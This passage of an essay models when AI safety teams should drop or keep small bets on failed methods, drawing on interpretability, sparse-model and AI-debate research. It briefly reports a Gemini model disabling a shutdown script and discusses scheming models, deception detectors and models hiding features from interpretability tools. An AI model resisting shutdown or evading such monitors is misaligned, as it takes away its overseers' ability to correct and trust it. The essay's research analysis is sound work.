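| 20% | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

"Never" means that the alternative would be better even with no deadline. If the repair has a 5% chance of success and the alternative is worth 8 units, the researchers should stop waiting whether they expect powerful AI in two years or in fifty. If the chance is 20%, they should stop only if their median estimate of the time left is barely a year. Two people who agree about AI timelines could easily disagree about whether a repair has a 5% or a 20% chance of success, particularly if one of them invented the method.

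These guesses also affect how much a team loses by choosing wrongly. At m = 3 in the original example, choosing to wait loses only 0.7 units, which is too little to justify a long debate. If the true chance of success is 20%, waiting is worth 10 units, and a team that switches to the alternative loses 4.3. An organisation with a month to decide would probably learn more from asking outsiders to estimate the variant's chances than from another forecast of AI progress.

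The break-even point, meaning the median time left that would justify waiting, also depends heavily on the guess for lead time. If the variant takes four years instead of three, the break-even rises from 4.7 years to 7.8. Each year of delay adds about three years, so a team that tends to miss its own deadlines should correct for that before it debates AI timeline forecasts.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) had the same difficulty with the broader question of whether safety researchers should prepare for AI within 20 years or for AI 20 to 70 years away. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate how likely each scenario was, how relevant current work was to it, and how much work it would receive in total. Their median answers made work on early AI about three times as valuable as work on later AI. Using the lowest answer to every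 question would have made it about an eighth as valuable, and the highest, about 150 times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, the median answers made work on later AI about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

Timelines can still change the decision. With the original 10% and 8 units, the alternative is better if the median timeline is one year, and waiting is better if it is twelve. But a team that cites timelines as its reason for stopping should check whether its own estimates would justify stopping even if timelines were longer.

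### What the researchers would do instead

The opportunity cost of waiting is the 8 units that these ten researchers would add to the other project. People easily get this number wrong. The project's achievements so far are a poor guide to it, because the project may already have all the people it can use.

Cotton-Barratt offers a rough way to estimate how quickly returns diminish. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to that chance, and the value of one extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total already done. If headcount is a fair stand-in for total work, ten researchers who join an area with 20 people add about eight times as much as they would in an equally important area with 200. So if everyone who leaves a failed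 method moves to the same popular replacement, the last to arrive may add very little. Halving the value of the alternative from 8 units to 4 cuts the break-even time from 4.7 years to 1.1.

Work on the promised variant also has diminishing returns. In the example, all ten researchers move together, but the tenth person on a repair probably adds much less than the first, so splitting the team between the two options could work better than choosing either one.

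Some researchers also lose more than others by switching. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews evidence that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their past research. The evaluator praised the data but thought there might be other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. The evidence covers science and technology in general, and switching between interpretability methods is a small move. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks its members' skills have transferred well.

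But even a moderate penalty could change the answer. If switching reduced the alternative from 8 units to 6, the break-even would fall to 2.0 years. If the researchers also needed six months of retraining, it would fall to 1.4 years. These losses vary from person to person, so the people with the least invested in the failed method should usually leave first, though they may also have the least say in the decision.

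The opportunity cost also includes compute, which a count of researchers leaves out. In Gan's baseline scenario, an AI company gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. A variant that needs many runs on the largest models could use much of that 5%. If other safety teams would have used the same compute to produce 2 units on the same schedule as the alternative, the true opportunity cost is 10 units, and waiting can't be the better choice at any value of m. A company could instead take the compute from customers or capability research. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence over four years.

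Growth in compute can also be a reason to put off a test that needs a lot of it. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, so an experiment that would take up a fifth of the safety budget today would take up a tenth of it in half a year. Waiting helps only if the researchers have something useful to do in the meantime.

Experienced people may be the scarcest resource. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, expects talent to be the bottleneck if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by then, since new projects need time to start and new researchers need time to train. If that is right, the money saved by closing a project is worth much less than the staff time it frees. If nobody else could supervise the alternative, having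 a senior researcher spend one day a week on the variant could be a greater loss than having several junior researchers spend all week on it.

### Which work loses most by delay

A team could also postpone the variant instead of starting it today. In the formula, a one-year delay multiplies the value of any project by 2^(−1/m), however long the project takes, so at m = 3 every project loses 21% of its value. In practice, some work loses far more value from delay than other work, and some work benefits from waiting.

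In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord examined how the timing of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters affects its value. He called the main reason to delay "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help, so early work on a specific problem may address the wrong one. Someone else might also have done the work anyway, or better tools might have made it easier later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

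But experts then put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. With three years left, people have much less time to use what they learn. A year's delay at m = 3 is worthwhile only if it raises the variant's chance of success from 10% to at least about 12.6%. Such an increase is possible when the promise is that a method will work on larger models, because the model needed to test it may become available within the year. It is less likely when the promise is about a new design that the team could test now.

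Ord thought that course setting, his term for work that changes direction, should come early because people heading the wrong way lose more the longer they continue. A quick test that could rule out the variant is work of this kind, so the same team might reasonably run it immediately and put off the rest of the repair.

He also wanted people to invest early in skills and in recruiting others, since the benefits last for years. Short timelines weaken this advice. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. At m = 3, the chance that the deadline arrives within the year is just enough to cancel even 25% growth. At m = 12, the yearly loss is only about 6%, so 10% growth is enough to make the investment worthwhile.

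In an addendum, Ord credited Cotton-Barratt with a further reason for doing specific work early. If the deadline comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. In the worked example, this favours the alternative, which is the only option ready for a deadline two years away. Forethought gives some reason to put more weight on later deadlines. It estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is automated around 2035 rather than by 2027, partly because institutions would have more time to adapt. Forethought still considers it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on the shorter timeline.

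Ord was least sure about serial depth, the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Even a large crew can't start the second floor of a skyscraper before the first. Research with many such stages has to start early, but he didn't know how early. The business examples he had seen suggested a couple of years at most.

*a note about differential technological development* gives serial depth much more weight. In its toy model, aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year blocks. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that each take 25 years, however many people are hired. If powerful AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal even if the other 900 person-years get done. With m = 12, the formula gives a 25-year project a 24% chance of finishing in time, and with m = 3 the chance is 0.3%.

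The toy numbers illustrate the idea and aren't an estimate. According to the post, theoretical work is probably mostly serial, while work closely tied to observing current systems is probably easier to divide. One commenter objected that the post's examples of serial work were all mathematical or theoretical, whereas engineering can speed up greatly when more people join, as it has in wartime. Another reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, so there may be no list of tasks to divide among the new people.

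Most repairs to a failed method probably fall between these cases. If most of the variant's three years consists of experiments that could run in parallel, the ten researchers could postpone it for a year and recover some of the time later by adding staff. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, adding staff would not recover the time, and postponing the work for a year would delay the variant by a full year.

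## Keeping a method alive with a small team

In the calculations so far, the ten researchers always moved together. One of them could instead stay with the failed method while the other nine leave. People who defend slow methods often propose something like this, and their argument has four premises:

1. A small bet, meaning one or two researchers who stay on the method, costs little.
2. They can find out before the deadline whether the promised variant is likely to work.
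3. If it is, other researchers can join them early enough for developers to use the result.
4. Somebody has to stay with the method, because otherwise nobody will be able to expand it.

Someone who accepts all four can still agree with much of the argument against waiting, including that the deadline may be close and that most of the team should probably leave. They would object only to the last people leaving before anyone has run a small test.

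### Paying for research in stages

The economics paper *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) shows why a cheap test can be so valuable. It considers projects that a funder pays for in stages and can stop at any point. The benefits come only at the end, but each stage reveals something about how large they will be. Paying for the first stage can therefore be right even when the whole project would cost more than its expected benefit.

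Suppose a pilot costs $1 million and the full project costs another $9 million. The result has a 10% chance of being worth $50 million and is otherwise worth nothing. A funder who commits to everything at the start spends $10 million for an expected return of $5 million. If the funder instead pays for the pilot first, and the pilot shows for certain whether the idea works, there is a 90% chance of stopping after losing $1 million and a 10% chance of spending the other $9 million and getting $50 million back. The expected profit is then 0.1 × $41 million − $1 million, or $3.1 million.

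The $8.1 million improvement is the option value of the pilot. It comes entirely from not paying for the second stage when it would be wasted, since the idea itself is no better than before. It disappears if the pilot reveals nothing or if the funder would go ahead whatever the pilot showed. The second case is a real danger when the people who run the pilot also decide what happens next.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies a related problem, in which somebody has several uncertain projects, must use resources to find out how good each one is, and can use only the best. It is often better to test long shots first. Suppose a team has two ideas for catching tampering, and testing either one takes resources worth 2 units. Idea A will be worth 6 or 10 units, with equal chances. Idea B has a 20% chance of being worth 25 units and is otherwise worthless. If the team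 could test only one, it should choose A, which is worth 6 units on average after subtracting the resources used in testing, while B is worth 3. But if it can test both, starting with B is better (7.8 units on average) than starting with A (7.4), because the team can skip testing A if B succeeds, but would still need to test B even after the best result from A.

Weitzman's rule gives each project a score, which is the guaranteed result that would leave someone indifferent between testing the project and keeping what they have. Here A scores 6 and B scores 15. The team tests the project with the highest score first, and stops once it has a result that beats every remaining score. A project's score depends mainly on how good its result might be, because if the result is bad, the team loses only the effort of the test. Weitzman handled slow tests by discounting results that arrive later, and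 a constant yearly chance of the deadline arriving has the same effect as a discount rate. His rule assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is probably not true of several repairs to the same method.

### One researcher for a year

At m = 3, the ten researchers in the worked example should all leave, because the variant is worth 5.0 units to them and the alternative is worth 5.7. Suppose instead that nine leave and one spends a year testing a small-scale version of the variant. The test passes 80% of variants that would work and 10% of those that would not.

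Of 100 variants like this one, 10 would work, and 8 of those would pass. Of the 90 that wouldn't work, 9 would pass anyway. So 8 of the 17 variants that pass would work, which means a pass raises the chance that a variant works from 10% to 47%.

After a pass, all ten researchers switch to the variant, which still takes them three years. The variant is now worth 47 × 2^(−3/3), or 23.5 units. They give up other work worth 5.7 units, so they gain 17.9. But there is only a 17% chance of a pass, and a 79% chance that the deadline hasn't arrived by the end of the test, so the bet is worth 17.9 × 0.17 × 0.79, or about 2.4 units.

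It takes much less work. The alternative takes ten people three years, so one researcher-year is a thirtieth of that work, or about 0.2 units. Moving all ten researchers straight to the variant would lose 0.7 units compared with the alternative. Testing the same variant first, with the same chance of success, gives a net gain of about 2.2 units. This is a small example of Roberts and Weitzman's result.

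| Median time left (m) | Value of the bet | Cost of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| 4 years | 3.1 | 0.21 |

If m is below about seven months, the variant would take too long for anyone to switch to it, even after a passing test result, so the bet is worth nothing. The bet becomes worth making at about nine months. Above 4.7 years, the ten researchers would be working on the variant anyway, and they would mainly use a test to decide when to leave.

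The decision to keep one researcher on the method depends much less on timelines than the decision about the whole team. Keeping one researcher is worthwhile whether the median estimate for powerful AI is one year away or four. People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive could therefore agree to do this, as long as they agree about the test.

The test has to be informative enough to change what the others do. At m = 3, they would switch only if the variant had at least an 11.3% chance of success. If the test passed 40% of good variants and 36% of bad ones, a pass would raise the chance only from 10% to 11%. No one would switch, so the bet would have been worth nothing, even though the researcher had learned something from a year of work.

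### Too small to learn anything

The 80% in the example is probably the hardest of these numbers to achieve. One researcher may lack the skills, compute or time to test a variant fairly, and then good variants will fail for reasons unrelated to the idea.

Suppose a badly equipped researcher's test passes only 20% of good variants and still passes 10% of bad ones. A pass now raises the chance of success to just 18%, and the bet is worth 0.3 units, barely more than it costs. A failure is worse, because the variant still has a 9% chance of working, almost the same as before the test, but the organisation now has a year of discouraging results that seem to justify dropping the method. A team that is too small can therefore lead the organisation to abandon a method by mistake.

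A larger team doesn't guarantee a more informative test. Many people worked on sparse autoencoders in the six months after Anthropic published an influential paper on them, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it learned little in that time about whether the autoencoders would work as it had hoped. Nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction needed to be.

The team now asks whether success on a proposed test would make the researchers believe they had made progress towards their goal. If not, they need a different test. A funder could usefully ask the same question before the year begins. The team also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a test. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. Such a detector would do very well on a test made of these cases but miss strategic deception. The tampering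 tool could fail in the same way if all the tampering in the test jobs were crude.

Some evidence suggests that very small teams can learn a lot. Google DeepMind describes several projects it supervised at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and credits two people with each. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in all of its training data, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando studied why models make things up and found internal features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. When they altered these features, the model would invent answers to questions it should have declined, or say it didn't know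 the answers to easy ones.

But the team chose these successes as illustrations, and the researchers had experienced supervisors and were following up new ideas. Someone who keeps working alone on a method that their colleagues have just given up on may find it harder to get good supervision, or even much attention for their results.

It also helps if the small team tries the easy things first. Google DeepMind investigated why its Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources on one this large, so the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning and changing its instructions. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they didn't need anything more complicated. Similarly,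 the researcher who stays with the tampering tool should spend the first few days checking whether the linear probe has improved enough to make the variant unnecessary.

### Expanding the method in time

If the test takes a year and the full repair takes another three, the variant will be ready four years from now. At m = 3, there is only a 40% chance that this is early enough. The value of 2.4 units already includes that chance, but it holds only if the other nine researchers switch on the day the variant passes the test.

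In practice, the other researchers have to be convinced by the result, wind down their current work and relearn the method. If this takes six months, the value of the bet falls to 2.1 units, and if it takes a year, to 1.8. That is tolerable at m = 3, but at m = 1 a year's delay leaves the bet worth about 0.01 units, much less than it costs. So someone with very short timelines should worry less about the salary of the researcher who stays than about how quickly everyone else could come back. The organisation can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what result would trigger the switch and who would move.

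Adding people may also fail to speed up the repair, because some of the work has to happen in order, as the previous section explained. The bottleneck might instead be compute. If the method needs a great deal of it, then even after the method passes its test, someone will still have to persuade whoever controls the computers.

The fourth premise is too strong, because an organisation can restart a shelved method, even if that takes longer. But a shelved method produces no new evidence, so nobody gets a reason to restart it.

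Part-time work might cover some of this. Somebody with another job could rerun the old test whenever a much better model appears, which might take a few days a year. That would check the promise that the method will work on larger models, but not the promise of a new design, which somebody has to build first. Full-time work is better for that, but if only one researcher is doing it and resigns, the team may lose the option of returning to the method. A second researcher is partly insurance against this.

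### How many small bets the field can afford

Keeping one failed method alive may seem to take few people, but there are many failed methods. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from roughly 300 in 2022. Keeping two researchers on each of 50 failed methods would take 100 people, about a sixth of the 2025 total.

It is hard to say how many people now work on such methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field that organises about 800 links, warns that its compilers are not specialists in most of it and spent only about two hours on each entry. So its staffing estimates can probably distinguish a large research area from a tiny one, but not show whether a method has two people working on it or five. Counting the names listed would not be reliable either. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* names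 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who both have connections to the subject but should not count as full-time researchers on it.

Fields can also grow quickly. Research on the internal workings of AI models went from a handful of people to hundreds within five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. A method can remain available without keeping all of those people. Keeping a method available is harder in much smaller areas, where one person leaving could end the work.

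The worked example gives a rough way to decide which variants to test. At m = 3, a one-researcher test is worthwhile only if the variant has at least about a 2% chance of working. If the chance is 1%, passing the test raises it to about 7%, which is too low for anyone to switch. A method therefore has to be at least slightly plausible to justify a full-time researcher. But people probably can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

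An organisation that tests several variants has only one set of researchers to move to a variant that passes, so each extra test adds less. If it tests five equally promising variants and the results are independent, the first test adds 2.4 units but the fifth adds only 1.1, because another variant may already have passed. The fifth still adds several times what the organisation gives up to run it. On these numbers, half of a ten-person organisation could reasonably be testing failed methods.

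The calculation seems too generous. Organisations rarely have five failed methods that each have a 10% chance of a valuable recovery, and similar methods often fail for the same reason. It also counts only the researcher's time for each bet. Five small projects may need the same experienced supervisor or compete for the same computers, so the fifth could be much harder to support than the first. An organisation should include this supervision and computing before it calls a bet small.

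### Closing a small project

Small projects are probably easier to start than to close. Somebody reviews a large project's budget every year, but one researcher costs so little that senior people may never consider whether to close the project. The person who knows most about it is also the one whose work would end. And extending it by a few months always looks reasonable by itself, because the added expense is small.

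We can use the example to work out how many extensions to allow. If the variant fails its first test, its chance of working drops from 10% to 2.4%. A second year-long test, independent of the first and equally informative, would be worth 0.24 units and use 0.19, so it is barely worth running. If the variant fails again, its chance drops to about 0.5%. A third test would then be worth nothing, because nobody would switch to the variant even if it passed. But if the second test would largely repeat the first, as it often would, the organisation should stop after the first test.

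Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar rule from experience. In its own work, it aims to have a good indication within two weeks of whether a new direction is working, and to drop the direction if nothing looks promising. It advises other researchers to set a time limit before they start exploring and to review their progress when they reach it, ideally with somebody from outside the project. By then they should be looking for an objective task to test what they think they have found. If they don't have one and still want to continue, they should set a time limit for the extension too, and extend only once. The team worries that people otherwise spend many months on unproductive work.

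Two weeks would be far too short for most repairs to a failed method, and the team says the right period depends on how much the experiments cost, how long they take and how many people are involved. But the rest of the rule would work well here. For the tampering tool, the organisation could set a date a year away, name an outsider to judge the result, and decide now what score on 200 fresh jobs would count as a pass. It would allow one extension, with its own date.

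Any such rule will sometimes close a project too early, and Google DeepMind itself gives an example. Christina Lu led a MATS project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with a vague question about the nature of the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot normally presents. After a month or two of trying many things without a clear goal, the researchers noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the Assistant. They could then test concrete questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would probably have ended the project before they noticed this.

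Google DeepMind's team agrees that starting from a fixed task might have led this project nowhere. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it is often among the first to examine a new frontier model, when much is left to find, and because it has unusually good judgment about what to pursue. The first reason rarely applies to a failed method, since many people have usually studied it already and made the easy discoveries. If anything, that is a reason to set stricter limits for a failed method than for a new idea.

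### The dispute over fully understanding neural networks

The largest argument of this kind in interpretability is over whether researchers should still try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team has moved most of its effort elsewhere, and Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the idea is probably dead. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended it in a late 2025 post giving his personal view, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

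Gao has two main reasons for wanting full understanding. First, it can distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside, such as whether a model is behaving well or only scheming to appear so. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and slowly guess what is wrong, or use a proper debugger and immediately see that several assumptions were mistaken. Second, future AI will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why an alignment method works can better judge whether it will keep working, or may at least get a warning before it fails.

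He also thinks the field can measure its progress, which matters for the second premise of the small-bet argument. Researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Every technique currently scores zero on the most demanding versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to meet stricter ones over time. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give a funder a clear date by which the whole approach should have succeeded or failed.

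The best evidence for Gao's position is his own work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that are easier to understand from the start. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary model almost all of them are nonzero, so each part connects to many others. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

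The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, leaving a part called a circuit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections, and the researchers could say what each part did.

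The researchers also used their understanding of one model to predict a mistake. The model determined how to close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal. It did, and the model closed the brackets wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that lessons from sparse models apply more widely.

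However, Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say it will be infeasible to use this method to explain a frontier model completely or to train an interpretable one from scratch.

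They propose two ways round this. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then look for the same patterns in frontier models. The other is to link a sparse model to an existing one and study only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They have tried this link on a small four-layer model, and changing one part of the sparse model altered the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark as they expected. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also suggests looking for more efficient ways to train interpretable models. The company calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and does not guarantee that it will extend to more capable systems.

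One commenter on Gao's post thought the goal was unattainable because a person can't hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head. Gao might reply that the person only has to answer one question at a time and can look up the relevant detail. But to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the system could change it. If researchers settle for answers that are merely well supported, there is little reason, in the commenter's view, to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this weaker goal, but models have features that make it hard in practice. For instance, when researchers disable one part of a model, the rest can compensate, which hides what that part was doing.

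Even so, the same commenter liked most of the research that Gao wanted to continue, and "definitely" wanted it in the overall portfolio. The research might give researchers new abilities, and much of it seemed more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. The commenter suspected that the two disagreed very little about what people should do.

I think another commenter gave a better argument for the ambitious work than the appeal to a large payoff. If developers use a simple interpretability tool to choose between models or train them, they may favour models that hide whatever the tool looks for. Simple tools may eventually stop being useful for this reason, and a deeper understanding might last longer. The commenter thought the work could still succeed in time, partly because timelines may be longer than a few years. But they also said "promising" should mean that the work could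 lead somewhere after ten years of effort. At m = 3, the formula gives a ten-year project only a 10% chance of finishing before the deadline.

As a small bet, the sparse-model work does well on the first two premises, because the paper has only six authors and they learned something definite from small models. It does worse on the third. If the results keep improving, an organisation can add researchers within months, but it can't easily find 100 times as much compute. The plan to explain only one narrow behaviour has the best chance of avoiding this compute problem, and it would be useful sooner. That seems the strongest case for expansion, whatever one thinks of complete understanding.

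Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but defends the attempt because he thinks research should make big bets with big payoffs. Weitzman's rule partly supports him because it favours projects with a high upside. But it favours them because a failed test uses few resources, so it gives no reason to continue a project that is unlikely to succeed once the tests that need few resources have run out.

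### When everyone follows the same advice

Advice that is good for one organisation can go wrong if every organisation follows it. Google DeepMind's team said that the next interpretability researcher should probably choose more practical work, and that ambitious work should continue. But every organisation can think of its own researcher as the next one. If twelve organisations each have one person on a method, each might reassign its researcher in the same month because it expects the other eleven to stay.

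Philip Kitcher (1990) described the general problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. Suppose two laboratories want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 50% chance of success if one laboratory uses it, and 55% if both do. Method B has a 20% chance. If each laboratory picks the method more likely to work, both choose A, and they have a 55% chance of solving the problem. If they split up, the chance is 60%, because B sometimes succeeds when A fails. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants the credit may prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors.

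AI safety researchers who mostly care about the outcome shouldn't need that incentive, but they do need to know what everyone else is doing. One person who replied to Gao was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different approaches, and hoped people would continue to diversify. But nobody seems to have planned this division, and nothing prevents it from disappearing.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) showed how a community can lose a good method even when everybody is sensible and honest. In his model, scientists repeatedly use whichever of two methods looks better so far, and share their results. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, they may all drop it. After that it produces no new results, so they never discover the mistake. One of his examples is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study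 failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers lost interest until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s.

Zollman found that communities make this mistake less often if scientists see fewer of one another's results, or begin with stronger opinions, because they then try both methods for longer. If both conditions hold, the scientists can stay divided for too long. Diversity also slows agreement, which is a serious disadvantage under a deadline.

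Keeping a small team on the less promising method avoids some of that delay. Most researchers can move to the better-looking method immediately, while that team continues to produce evidence about the other. The field needs only one or two such teams for each method, but they have to know that they are the last ones working on it. Organisations that plan to stop work on a method could make this much easier by announcing it early enough for someone else to take over.

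## Methods that fail on small models and work on large ones

The one-researcher test in the previous section was worth running because it passed 80% of the variants that would work. A test on a small model may pass far fewer. If a method needs a capable model, even a good variant will fail on a small one, and the researcher will accurately report that it didn't work on that model.

Nobody seems to have counted how often methods that fail on small models work on larger ones, so the evidence is a handful of cases. In the case with the longest record, debate between AI systems, researchers changed the experiment as well as the model.

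### Reversals with the same set-up

The clearest reversals come from teams that ran one procedure on models of many sizes. The best-known examples date from 2022 and 2023.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) applied learning from human preferences to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training made the smaller models worse on a wide range of standard tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on those tests when given no worked examples, and no worse when given some. A team with only the small models could reasonably have concluded that the method always makes models less capable.

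In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues told models to avoid biased answers. The instruction started to work at about 22 billion parameters, and it generally worked better in larger models. They tested only some sizes, so the threshold may be a little lower. A later model of the same size may also be much more capable, so the threshold isn't a reliable basis for planning.

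*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to counting how often poor results reverse with scale. A public contest had collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. When Wei and colleagues tested a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest, performance began to improve on six of the tasks and kept getting worse on four. They suggested that these tasks contain a distraction that medium-sized models are just capable enough to be misled by, while large models can ignore it and do the real task.

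Six out of 11 is probably too high an estimate of the share of failed alignment methods that will work on larger models. The contest picked tasks because their trends looked bad over a limited range of model sizes, so some of those trends were likely to reverse anyway. The contest also measured how well models did tasks, whereas an alignment method can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Debate between AI systems

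In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. Developers would train the systems to win. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and people could then supervise AI that knows much more than they do.

Debate didn't help judges in the first tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to each question about a long text. Reading the arguments didn't make judges more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave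 judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they had the text and some quotations from it, and about 72% of the time when they also had the arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

No AI system took part in either experiment. People wrote the arguments and people judged them, so the models can't have been too small.

The first success also came from an experiment with human participants. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly from a university debating team and used questions from the same collection, but judges could no longer see the story, apart from short passages that the debaters quoted. Judges could now question the debaters and continue the debate until they were satisfied, at a small penalty for each extra round. They were right 84% of the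 time.

The two studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues used reading alone, whereas Michael and colleagues used "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer. Judges were right 74% of the time with a consultant, but could have done little better than guess without any help.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate made no detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was repeated. This failure looks much more like one that a better model could fix.

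A few months later, debate between AI models did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo and again hid the story from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

The set-up had changed along with the model, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the newer model. Each debater now wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The researchers had also tuned their instructions to the debaters, which Michael and colleagues thought they themselves might not have done enough.

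A tournament in the same paper gives better evidence. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models and had them argue against one another under the same rules. The underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else. More persuasive debaters led the judge to more accurate answers, while more persuasive consultants led the judge to less accurate ones. So capability seemed to help debate in particular, at least when the judge couldn't see the text.

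Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only on the reading tasks, where the judge did not have the text. On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the weakest judge did better alone, two middling judges gained a little or nothing from debate, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with it. Debate can therefore fail to help because the judge is too weak to follow it or because the judge is capable enough not to need it.

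Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the people or the assistant alone. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, judges on the reading tasks were more accurate with the consultant than with a debate. Debate still made judges much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly.

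### What newer models have changed

Results from 2026 are more encouraging for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. One copy of the debater proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

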